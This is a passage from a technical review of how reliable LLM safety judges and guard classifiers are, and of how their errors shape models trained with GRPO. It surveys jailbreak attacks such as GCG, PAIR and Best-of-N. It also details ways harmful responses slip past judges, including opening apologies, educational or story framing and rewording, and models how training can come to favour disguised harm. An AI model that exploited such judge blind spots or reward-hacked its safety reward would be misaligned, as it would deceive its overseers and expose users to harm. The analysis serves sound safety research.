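The pooled rate of excess verdict flips from rewording the policy was 3.5% to 7.6% for three of the small judges and close to zero for the fourth. The largest excess for a single kind of rewording was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash when the new version reordered the policy's clauses or switched between active and passive voice. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 9.1% when the policy's exceptions moved to a section at the front. The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess flips from rewording but changed 59% of its verdicts under the lenient policy.

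In Weng and colleagues' study, the real change altered several times as many verdicts as the cosmetic ones for every judge. This is evidence against their conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. Testing a real change is necessary because a judge that ignores the policy would pass a test that used only cosmetic changes. But the study doesn't establish whether a judge would notice a change in what the agent did. No one seems to have run the full test yet, which would use harmful text and have people decide which edits change the harm.

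### Apologies

There is much more evidence about invariance alone. In the best-known study, *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models judge which of two responses was safer, or whether they were equally safe. The 2,303 pairs covered misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse material. They then added features that do not affect safety, such as an opening apology, a fake source, a friendly closing offer of help or extra length.

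In the first test, the judge compared a response with a copy that opened with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, followed by all the original content. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the copy with the apology safer, by a margin of up to 98 percentage points, and eight other judges favoured it by 39 to 83 points. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

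In the second test, which was closer to ordinary use, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. The gap between 98% and 15 points makes sense because the two copies in the first test were identical except for the apology. Even a slight preference for apologies would lead a judge that doesn't declare ties to pick the apologetic copy every time. The 98% therefore shows how consistently the judge prefers apologies, but not how strongly.

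When a judge's scores are used as rewards, though, even a small preference can affect training if it is consistent. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are equally harmful, and a judge that gives graded scores puts the probability of harm at 0.95 for seven of them and 0.93 for the one with an apology. The rewards, one minus these probabilities, are 0.05 and 0.07. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the apologetic response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the judge had passed it and flagged the others. In practice, random variation in the other scores would reduce this advantage.

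Longer versions of the same text had little effect. In the first test, most judges that reacted to the extra length called the longer copy less safe. In the second, the extra length changed win rates by at most 2 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies found a preference for length because their longer responses also contained more information. Judges usually penalized responses that included fake sources.

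The 11 judges are old by now. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on tasks that included safety. They repeated the question, added random characters to the judge's instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. The judges changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average. These edits didn't change the tone of the judged text, so we can't conclude that an apology in that text no longer sways newer judges.

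Guard classifiers seem less stable when the text itself changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six of them and found that paraphrasing reversed under 1% of confident "safe" labels but 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" labels. If the original labels were right, rewording alone turns many correct flags into missed harm. However, some of the changes may have corrected false alarms, and round percentages like 50, 60 and 75 suggest that the unsafe groups were small.

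### Empty assent and educational framing

Judges can also react to a willing tone. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call a response harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the request and would help fulfil it. For each harmful prompt, they collected four harmful responses and eight harmless ones. The harmless ones were three safe replies (such as refusals), three answers to unrelated prompts, one repetition of the request and one agreement to help that gave no help, along the lines of "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it.

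A judge earns half the credit for a prompt if it scores every harmful response above every safe one. It earns the other half if it also scores the harmful responses above the unrelated and useless ones, and part of that half if they tie. The best existing instructions for a prompted judge, used with GPT-4o, earned 0.750 out of 1.

Many of the errors came from responses that agreed to a harmful request but gave no harmful content. The widely used instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench explicitly tell the judge to count such responses as safe. GPT-4o still gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, so it wrongly flagged nearly all of them. For a prompt about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it flagged the empty agreement in all three runs, but flagged an answer that listed real methods, framed as an academic exploration, in only two.

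More seriously, several guard classifiers passed harmful content when a response framed it as negative examples for education. Llama Guard gave these responses an average harm score of 0.082, about the same as it gave refusals. If the reward were one minus the harm score, these responses would receive about 0.92.

A simple measure of word overlap scored 0.823, higher than any of the existing judges. It calculates the share of words in a known harmful answer that also appear in the response, so an empty assent, which contains few of those words, scores low. This result doesn't show that word overlap measures harm, and a policy could evade the measure by using different words. The method also needs a known harmful answer for every prompt. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 examples, 200 of which they had labelled by word overlap. It scored 0.896, so a little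 training can largely correct the error judges make on empty assent.

### When surface features give away the labels

Comparing judges with human labels often fails to reveal these faults, because a judge can score well on many label sets without measuring harm. Suppose a label set contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless responses, and 80% of the harmless ones but only 5% of the harmful ones contain an apology. A program that passes every response with an apology and flags the rest has a missed-harm rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. It agrees with the labels 87.5% of the time, and its J is 0.75. If the policy then learns to open every harmful response with an apology, the missed-harm rate rises to 100%.

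Chen and colleagues propose measuring how much room a label set leaves for a judge to prove itself:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best predictor that sees only surface features

The surface predictors use length, punctuation, the frequency of hedging words and short runs of characters. On four public sets in which a judge picks the better of two responses, these predictors chose correctly 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench tries to prevent a preference for length by using preferred answers that are generally no longer than the rejected ones. As a result, the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs. The lowest figure, 54.7%, was for RM-Bench, which includes each answer in three styles and pairs them in every combination, so style is a weak clue to which answer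 is right.

Those sets mostly concern general quality, but safety benchmarks have similar problems. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined six benchmarks for judging whether a request is safe given an image. In one of them, a rule based only on image file size gets 82.3% of the labels right, although the same kind of rule reaches no more than 58.2% on the other five. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers of malicious prompts and found that 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts that failed on prompts from a new dataset. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that a classifier that only counts words can do well on some standard safety benchmarks, but does much worse when the telltale words in the test are missing from its training data.

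A judge doesn't necessarily use a feature just because that feature predicts the labels. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) separates three questions: whether the feature predicts the labels, whether it correlates with the judge's decisions, and whether changing only that feature changes the decisions. In one sample of agent records, command length alone was enough to rank a random attack above a random honest run 91% of the time, but this answers only the first question. Only the third tests whether the judge depends on the feature, and answering it requires an edit, such as the added apologies.

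### Errors that a policy could use

A reward can change only behavior that the policy controls. A flaw in the judge may therefore be harmless in training even if it would invalidate a comparison between two chatbots, and a small flaw may matter a great deal if the policy's behavior can trigger it.

| What the judge reacts to | Can the policy change it? | Likely effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
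| Order of two responses | No | Noise, if the order is random |
| Wording of the written policy | No | Moves the line between safe and unsafe, whatever the policy writes |
| Empty assent | Yes | Discourages a useless response |
| Extra length | Yes | Little, or a slight push towards short responses |
| Opening apology | Yes | Usually rewards apologising before harmful content |
| Educational framing | Yes | Rewards harmful content presented as a lesson |
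| Choice of words | Yes | Rewards whichever phrasing the judge misses |

The order of the responses had the largest effect in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's more realistic test, shifting one judge's win rates by 29 points, about twice the largest shift from an apology. A policy can't control where its response appears in a comparison, though, and order doesn't affect a judge that scores one response at a time. But a policy can add an apology in a dozen words without changing the instructions in its response. The KL penalty for doing so is also small, because a model that has learned to refuse already opens many responses that way. Training experiments would be needed to show whether policies find such errors.

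Low sensitivity is a subtler problem. If a judge gives working and broken instructions the same score, it doesn't push the policy towards either, so any other part of the reward determines which one training reinforces. In OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, that other part is helpfulness, which would favour the working instructions.

A developer can measure S and R for a reward using the policy's own responses, since the policy already writes several to each prompt. Annotators would look for pairs that are equally harmful but differ in tone, and pairs that have the same tone but differ in harm. The judge's verdicts on these pairs would show how it handles the comparisons that GRPO makes, at least until training changes how the policy writes.

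## Do judges stay accurate on outputs unlike those they were tested on?

A judge's error rates describe only the responses it was tested on. A developer might test a judge on one chatbot's ordinary answers, then use it on another chatbot's answers, or on answers from a model that someone pressured to break its rules. Researchers call this difference between the test responses and the later ones distribution shift.

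Accuracy can fall even if the judge treats each kind of response exactly as it did before, because its overall missed-harm rate is a weighted average:

missed-harm rate = Σ (share of harmful responses that are of kind k) × (missed-harm rate on kind k)

Suppose a judge misses 4% of harmful answers written as numbered steps and 60% of those written as stories. On a test set where 95% of the harmful answers are numbered steps and the rest are stories, it misses 6.8% overall. If half of a model's harmful answers are stories, it misses 32%. A developer who has measured both rates can calculate the overall rate for any mix of the two. But if a kind of harmful answer never appeared in the test set, the developer doesn't know how often the judge misses it.

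### Newer models and other styles

The cleanest experiment on changing the model being judged tested judges on correctness rather than harm. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a question, both written by the same model. Some judges were trained on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

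On maths, judges seem to do best on the kind of answer they were trained on. Every judge trained on older models' answers was less accurate on newer models' answers, and nearly all the judges trained on newer answers did worse on older ones. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but that could explain only the first result. Retraining on newer answers always improved accuracy on them, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the retrained judges were about as good on old answers as the judges they replaced. Guard classifiers go through similar fine-tuning, so they probably also become less accurate on newer models' answers, though the drop could be larger or smaller when they judge harm.

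There is direct evidence on how changes of style affect judges of harm. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had left the harm in place. The table shows how often four classifiers, including Google's ShieldGemma and the HarmBench classifier, missed harmful responses.

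| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Each miss rate is based on only 50 harmful responses, so the largest rise, 24 points for the HarmBench classifier, is 12 extra misses. Part of that rise reflects general leniency towards stories, since the classifier's false-alarm rate also fell, from 22% to 14%, but its J still dropped from 0.66 to 0.50. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged more harmless responses when they were written as stories, 18% compared with 12%, so a style that makes one judge miss more harm may make another stricter.

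In GRPO, a judge's leniency towards stories matters when only some of the eight responses to a prompt are stories, because the stories get higher rewards than equally harmful responses that aren't stories.

Eiras and colleagues also altered the harmful responses in three ways meant to deceive the judges. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original set, rated every harmful response as safe under two of these alterations.

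### The Coin Flip study

Red-teaming changes the model's outputs more than a change of style does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judges scoring these outputs perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip".

The researchers drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests at random and put them to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They used five settings (the paper also says four, but lists five). In direct prompting, they simply asked, several times over. The other four were automated attacks:

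- GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same, with a judge's score guiding the search.
- PAIR has a second language model keep rewriting the request.
- Best-of-N, or BoN, makes small random changes to the characters and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

The judge StrongREJECT then scored all the outputs for harm from 0 to 1. People labelled only those that scored above 0.5, using a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and labels of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The labels measure willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

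Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The larger number is right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators to label another 4,272. The paper also reports 1,437 responses (78%) as harmful and 5,205 (22%) as harmless, which swaps the percentages. The counts are probably correct. According to the paper, each higher level of the scale had fewer responses, so levels 3 to 5, the ones counted as harmful, can't hold more than 60% of them. People therefore disagreed with StrongREJECT on almost four in five of the responses it had flagged, judging them harmless.

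To test the other judges, the researchers used 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack. Guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to a figure caption.

Accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's responses to direct prompting and 58% of the larger Gemma's. The 20 pairings average about 137 responses each, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so some of the variation is probably noise, and 45% is not clearly worse than guessing. Averaged over the other factors, the smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge.

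Accuracy also differed between categories of harm and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised the average to 70%, but part of that rise must be luck, because the researchers used the same verdicts to pick those requests and to calculate the average.

Moving the threshold between safe and harmful would not have made the judges accurate. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

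### Why near-chance accuracy does not carry over to all outputs

StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless response in this study as harmful, so these responses are much harder to judge than random outputs.

If 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, a judge that misses 10% of the harmful outputs and flags 1% of the harmless ones is right about 98.9% of all outputs. It flags 90 harmful outputs and 99 harmless ones, from which we build a balanced test set with 90 of each. A second judge with the same error rates would flag all 180 and score 50% if it made the same mistakes as the first, but would score about 94.5% if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. We therefore can't use the balanced test to distinguish a bad judge from a good one that shares StrongREJECT's mistakes.

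The study's results suggest that judges share mistakes. Judges reported to be right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right on only 17% to 30% of the responses that every other judge got wrong. Mistaken labels would also produce this pattern, as would responses near the border between levels 2 and 3, which both include incomplete answers. But wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of it, since a check of 90 annotation assignments found 95% agreement on which responses were harmful.

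The study's finding is narrower than its title. Once StrongREJECT has flagged an output from an attacked model, the verdicts of these four judges add little information about whether the output is harmful, so they are of little use as a second opinion. All four are fine-tuned judges from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about how a current general-purpose model with a careful prompt would perform.

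For a safety reward, the study's larger gap is in measuring missed harm. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT judged harmless, so the study can't estimate how much harm StrongREJECT missed. It also can't estimate how often the other judges miss harm in attacked outputs in general, because its harmful examples include only those StrongREJECT flagged. The researchers used this filter because most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget.

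### How searching collects a judge's errors

Red-teamers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the outputs. With many attempts, that rule turns a tiny false-alarm rate into near-certain success. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of its outputs, the chance of at least one flag in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

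If f is 0.1%, an attacker who knows nothing about the judge has a 1% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, a 63% chance in a thousand and an over 99.99% chance in ten thousand.

Real models do sometimes comply, so the flags are a mixture. The share of flagged outputs that are harmful is called precision:

precision = h(1 − m) / [ h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f ]

Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 96% when a fifth of all outputs are harmful but 8% when one in a thousand is. A long search reaches requests that the model almost never answers, so harmful outputs are rare there and nearly all the flags are mistakes.

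*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. On Gemma-3-1B, BoN had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. At the 22% precision found across the whole labelled set, a reported success rate of 90% would fall to about 20%.

This correction is too harsh when the judge has flagged several outputs for the same request. If each of five flags independently has a 22% chance of being right, there is a 71% chance that at least one is right. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. Extra flags help less if the judge misreads the request itself, because they may then all be wrong for the same reason.

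*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper that shares an author with the Coin Flip study, reports a more favorable result for repeated sampling. Two people checked 400 outputs that the same StrongREJECT judge had flagged, including some from runs with only one flagged output, where a false alarm would matter most. Correcting for false alarms lowered success rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still succeeded far more often than asking once. The correction often reduced its success rate less, because most runs contained several harmful outputs. The two results are compatible if the models in the earlier study complied fairly often, while BoN's thousands of attempts were mostly on requests that models almost always refused.

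Judge errors can also differ between attacks for reasons unrelated to the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that attacks that add nonsense strings may produce muddled responses, and that common judges wrongly flag some of these responses as harmful. Such an attack could then appear more successful than another that elicits just as much harm.

Some methods keep the output with the highest score, which collects errors more directly. If real differences and judge errors both follow a normal distribution, then on average

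error in the winner's score = (error variance / total variance) × (winner's lead over the average score)

In the invented GRPO example with a generalizability coefficient of 0.59, error made up 41% of the variance, so it would also make up 41% of the top-scoring output's lead over the average. That lead is about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of ten outputs and about 3.9 for the best of ten thousand, so searching through more outputs selects one with a larger error.

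GCG-REINFORCE goes further and uses the judge's score to decide what to try next. PAIR may do something similar. The Coin Flip paper describes PAIR as using feedback from a safety judge, but also lists it among the attacks that work without one. The paper found that human-rated harm did not consistently rise as attacks progressed, and suggests that the attacks may be optimizing for noise in the judge's scores. But the human labels again cover only flagged outputs, so this measure could stay flat if an attack produced harmful outputs increasingly often without making each one worse.

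A developer searching for safe responses faces the opposite error, collecting harmful responses that the judge missed. Suppose 95% of a model's responses to a request are harmful, and the developer keeps sampling until the judge passes one to use as a training example. A judge that misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would pass 14.4% of all responses, and about two thirds of those would be harmful. Reinforcement learning against a judge is a much longer search of this kind, and it also changes the model that produces the responses.

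### Newer judges and records of agents

AI agents carry out tasks with software tools, and a record of an agent at work looks very different from a short chat. *AgentDoG* (2026) compared guard classifiers with general-purpose models on three benchmarks of such records, and the general-purpose models did significantly better on all three. ShieldGemma caught less than 10% of the unsafe records. It had already missed half of the harmful chat responses in a test by Eiras and colleagues, so the switch from chats to agent records can't explain all of its failures.

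Larger classifiers may not solve the problem. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard classifiers on harmful tasks that had been split into harmless-looking steps. Given all the steps, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27% of the tasks. Three sizes of the newer Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, flagged 15% to 17%. The paper suggests that training data, rather than model size, limits the classifiers. They were given only descriptions of the tasks, with no record of what the agent did, so these figures don't measure how often they miss harmful responses.

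Judges can do much better when harm has a visible outcome. For *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people checked equal numbers of attacks that a judge had called successful and unsuccessful, comparing the record of each run with the attack's specific intended effect. On average, they agreed with the judge that helped build the data set 94% of the time and with the judge used in the final evaluation 98% of the time. All the errors were attacks wrongly called successful, so about 12% of the first judge's reported successes and 4% of the second's were wrong. Those rates are far below the 78% among StrongREJECT's flags, probably in large part because success was defined more clearly.

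Unlike the Coin Flip study, this audit examined both kinds of verdict, and it found no missed attacks. But a judge can miss much of the harm even when a sample of the outputs it passed contains none. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 outputs, and 66 of the flags are correct. People then label 300 of the 9,700 passed outputs and find nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the passed outputs, or about 96, could still be harmful, and the judge would then have missed 59% of the harmful outputs. Lowering that 59% limit to 10% would take more than 3,000 labels on passed outputs, all of them harmless.

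## How does judge error pass into a model trained on its verdicts?

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still produce very different models, depending on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is good or bad, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as an opening apology. If a judge wrongly favors responses that open with an apology, the model can learn to write apologies, but random errors give it no such pattern to learn.

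### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with random errors. Let p be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are harmful, m the judge's missed-harm rate and f its false-alarm rate. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. Harmless responses pass with probability 1 − f and harmful ones with probability m, so the average reward is

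q = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pm = 1 − f − Jp

where J is Youden's index, 1 − m − f. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward with this average is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by σ, so in a large group the average advantages are

harmless response: (1 − f − q)/σ = Jp/σ

harmful response: (m − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

The gap between them is J/σ. Rad and colleagues then treat the policy as choosing between a good and a bad response, and find that one small training step changes the share of harmful responses by

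change in p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because GRPO needs both kinds of response to compare. The other appears because probabilities near 0 or 1 move slowly. Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so harm shrinks when J is above zero, drifts when J is zero and grows when J is negative.

The invented judge from earlier misses 50% of harmful responses and flags 2.1% of harmless ones. If it scores a policy that produces 6% harmful responses, the average reward is 0.95 and σ is 0.22. Harmless responses then get an average advantage of +0.13 and harmful ones −2.07, a gap of 2.2. A perfect judge would give a gap of 4.2, so this judge removes harm about half as fast. It becomes relatively slower as harm gets rarer, because false alarms keep σ from shrinking as much as it would with a perfect judge. At 0.1% harm, it removes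 harm about a tenth as fast.

Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast training goes but not where it ends. They tested this on Python problems by running each program against tests and then flipping some of the verdicts at random. Before training, their model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong programs passed | Correct programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
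|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, since even a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The claim about the end point has less support because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

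Other experiments mostly agree, with exceptions. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, a Qwen model scored 72% on a maths test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, completely random rewards, for which J is zero, raised a Qwen maths model's score by 21 points. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so quirks of Qwen models could distort the whole literature.

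### Which random error costs more?

Of the two judges with a J of 0.3, the one that rejected correct programs led to a better model than the one that passed wrong programs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same order for a small maths model. Under GRPO, passing 10% of wrong answers lowered the score by 1.6 points, while rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered it by 0.6.

Rad and colleagues conclude that it is especially dangerous for a judge to pass bad responses, and they link this to how fast errors disappear late in training. But their formulas for late training imply the opposite, since they predict faster progress when the judge never rejects a good response. The ratio J/σ explains the coding result better and shows why that result may not apply to safety. The table gives J/σ for two judges with the same J of 0.3.

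| Share of bad responses | Judge passes 70% of bad responses, no false alarms | Judge flags 70% of good responses, no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 87% (the coding model before training) | 0.68 | 1.56 |
| 6% (a fairly safe chatbot) | 2.26 | 0.67 |

When most responses are bad, as in the coding runs, random misses slow training more than random false alarms. When most are harmless, random false alarms slow it more, because they make the few correct flags harder to learn from. These figures assume large groups. With eight responses per prompt, the gaps are closer together (0.60 and 0.75 in the first row, 0.77 and 0.60 in the second), but the order stays the same. So if a judge's errors were random, a developer training a fairly safe chatbot should worry more about false alarms than misses.

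### When one kind of harm always passes

All of this assumes that every harmful response is equally likely to pass the judge. Real judges pass some kinds of harmful response more often than others. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was lenient towards stories.

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate what happens without this assumption. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible policy is then

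final probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Call the distribution on the right the target. For any policy, a little algebra gives

average reward − β·KL(policy ‖ start) = β·log Z − β·KL(policy ‖ target)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals the target.

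With random errors, the average reward is 1 − f for a harmless response and m for a harmful one, so the formula multiplies the odds of harm by exp(−J/β). At β = 0.1, the invented judge would reduce harm from 6% to 0.05%, and a perfect judge would reduce it to 0.0003%. Random noise therefore changes the end point under a KL penalty, as Rad and colleagues and Gupta and Joshi both note, but harm still falls a long way.

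Systematic errors can give a very different result. Suppose a policy can respond to a dangerous request in three ways. It refuses 70% of the time, and the judge gives refusals a reward of 0.9. It gives an obviously harmful answer 29.9% of the time, for a reward of 0. The remaining 0.1% of the time, it gives a harmful answer in disguise, perhaps instructions presented as a history lesson, and the judge gives it the full reward of 1.

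| | Refusals | Obvious harm | Disguised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| β = 0.04 | 98.3% | almost none | 1.7% |
| β = 0.015 | 47% | almost none | 53% |
| β = 0.01 | 3% | almost none | 97% |

With the same judge and starting model, training at β = 0.1 reduces total harm from 30% to 0.4%, but training at β = 0.01 produces a policy that is harmful 97% of the time.

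The model switches from refusals to disguised harm when the extra reward exceeds the penalty for making disguised harm as common as refusals. Disguised harm earns 0.1 more than a refusal but starts out 700 times rarer, so the penalty is β × log 700, or 6.55β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.66, far more than the extra reward. At β = 0.01 it is 0.07, which is less than the extra reward, so the model switches. Because the penalty depends on the logarithm of rarity, it rises by only about a third if disguised harm starts out ten times rarer.

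Measuring the judge's accuracy before training would not help the developer choose between these values of β, because the results are the same in every row of the table. If we count a reward above 0.5 as a pass, the judge classifies 99.9% of the starting responses correctly. It raises no false alarms and misses 0.33% of harmful responses, for a J of 0.997. Even a test on 300 randomly chosen harmful responses would have a 37% chance of containing no disguised ones.

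The theory of random errors fails here because J changes during training. For graded rewards, the equivalent of J is the average reward for harmless responses minus the average reward for harmful ones. This difference starts at 0.90. Once training has removed the obvious harm, only disguised harm is left, and the difference becomes 0.9 − 1, or −0.10. The judge, which was excellent at the start, now rewards harmful responses more than harmless ones on average.

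Egashira and colleagues found in controlled training runs that when a judge's errors were systematic, neither its error rates nor J predicted the outcome. Gupta and Joshi note that there is still no general theory of how such errors affect GRPO. The outcome depends heavily on exposure, meaning how often the policy produces a pattern that the judge wrongly rewards.

### Why a rare pass gets a large advantage in GRPO

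The formula describes where training would end with unlimited time and a perfectly flexible model. What happens along the way depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If k of N responses pass, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the advantages for a 0-or-1 reward:

passed response: +√((N − k)/k)

flagged response: −√(k/(N − k))

A single pass among eight responses gets the familiar +2.65, and a single pass among 64 gets +7.94.

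When few responses pass, GRPO gives each one a large weight, but their small number partly offsets this. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if a share s of responses pass, their combined weight in the update is √(s(1 − s)), or about 0.10 when 1% pass. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, it would be s(1 − s), or about 0.01, so the division makes their combined weight about ten times as large.

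The policy must also produce disguised harm before training can reinforce it. If 0.1% of responses contain disguised harm, it appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight. But a run as large as Lee and colleagues', with 76,800 responses, would still contain about 77 examples if every prompt were of this kind.

When a disguised response appears in a group of eight, it gets the same advantage, +2.65, whether the other seven are openly harmful or are refusals that each earn 0.9. GRPO discards the size of the difference in reward, as it did with the slightly favoured apology earlier.

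This makes the invented case more worrying than the table suggests. If only refusals and disguised harm are left, their rewards differ by 0.1 and the standard deviation of the mixture is at most 0.05, so their advantages differ by at least 2. Putting advantages in place of rewards in the KL formula multiplies the odds of disguised harm by at least exp(2/β). At β = 0.1 that is about 485 million, enough to overcome starting odds of 1 to 700. A penalty that held disguised harm to 0.4% with raw rewards would therefore fail under GRPO. In practice the judge's scores for refusals would vary, which would increase the standard deviation and weaken the effect. But at β = 0.1, it would take random scatter of about 0.15 to keep the model from switching to disguised harm, which is more than the 0.1 gap between the rewards.

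Researchers have tried two changes to the step that divides by each group's standard deviation. *TRiMS* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so that a group with one rare pass can't dominate the update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) drops the division. This improved both the quality and the variety of the responses when the rewards were noisy and graded, but made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact and yes-or-no.

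### Yes-or-no rewards and probabilities

A developer could also round the judge's scores. With a cut-off at 0.5, refusals and disguised harm both get a reward of 1 and obvious harm gets 0. The KL formula then multiplies the probabilities of refusals and disguised harm by the same factor, so they keep their starting proportions. Disguised harm ends at 0.1/70.1, or 0.14%, however small β is. Dymetman shows that for any yes-or-no reward, the target approaches the starting model with all the rejected responses removed as β shrinks. GRPO behaves similarly, because a group that contains only refusals and disguised harm has equal rewards and gives the policy no learning signal.

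But this protection disappears if the judge's verdicts on refusals are noisy. Suppose the judge flags one refusal in ten at random and always passes disguised harm. The average reward is then 0.9 for refusals and 1 for disguised harm, as with the graded judge, and the KL formula gives the same end points. Random false alarms on refusals can therefore lead training to favor harm that the judge systematically misses. A developer who uses yes-or-no rewards should check how consistently the judge passes plain refusals, even though wrongly flagging one seems harmless.

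Rounding a score to a yes-or-no verdict also throws away information. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this loss in models trained to draw a box around an object in a photo. Models trained on a yes-or-no reward did as well as the one trained on the full score at the easiest standard, but worse at standards stricter than their cut-off. A safety judge with a cut-off would likewise give a grudging half-refusal the same reward as a clear, helpful refusal if both passed.

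Training can also narrow a model's outputs when the model can't represent the target. In a small example by Dymetman, a three-symbol sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The model could see only the previous symbol, so it couldn't learn the rule directly. At β = 0.1, it produced one passing sequence 97% of the time and almost never produced the other eight. A yes-or-no reward scores all passing responses equally, so a model that narrows in this way could settle on a bad one. Rad and colleagues' equations suggest that GRPO usually favours the passing response that was most common at the start of training, which for a safety-trained model would probably be a refusal.

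Whether rounded rewards or probabilities work better in practice has to be tested. *Echo-N1* (2025) found that rounded rewards gave better results in training for empathetic conversation and also delayed reward hacking. Lee and colleagues have tried both with safety judges.

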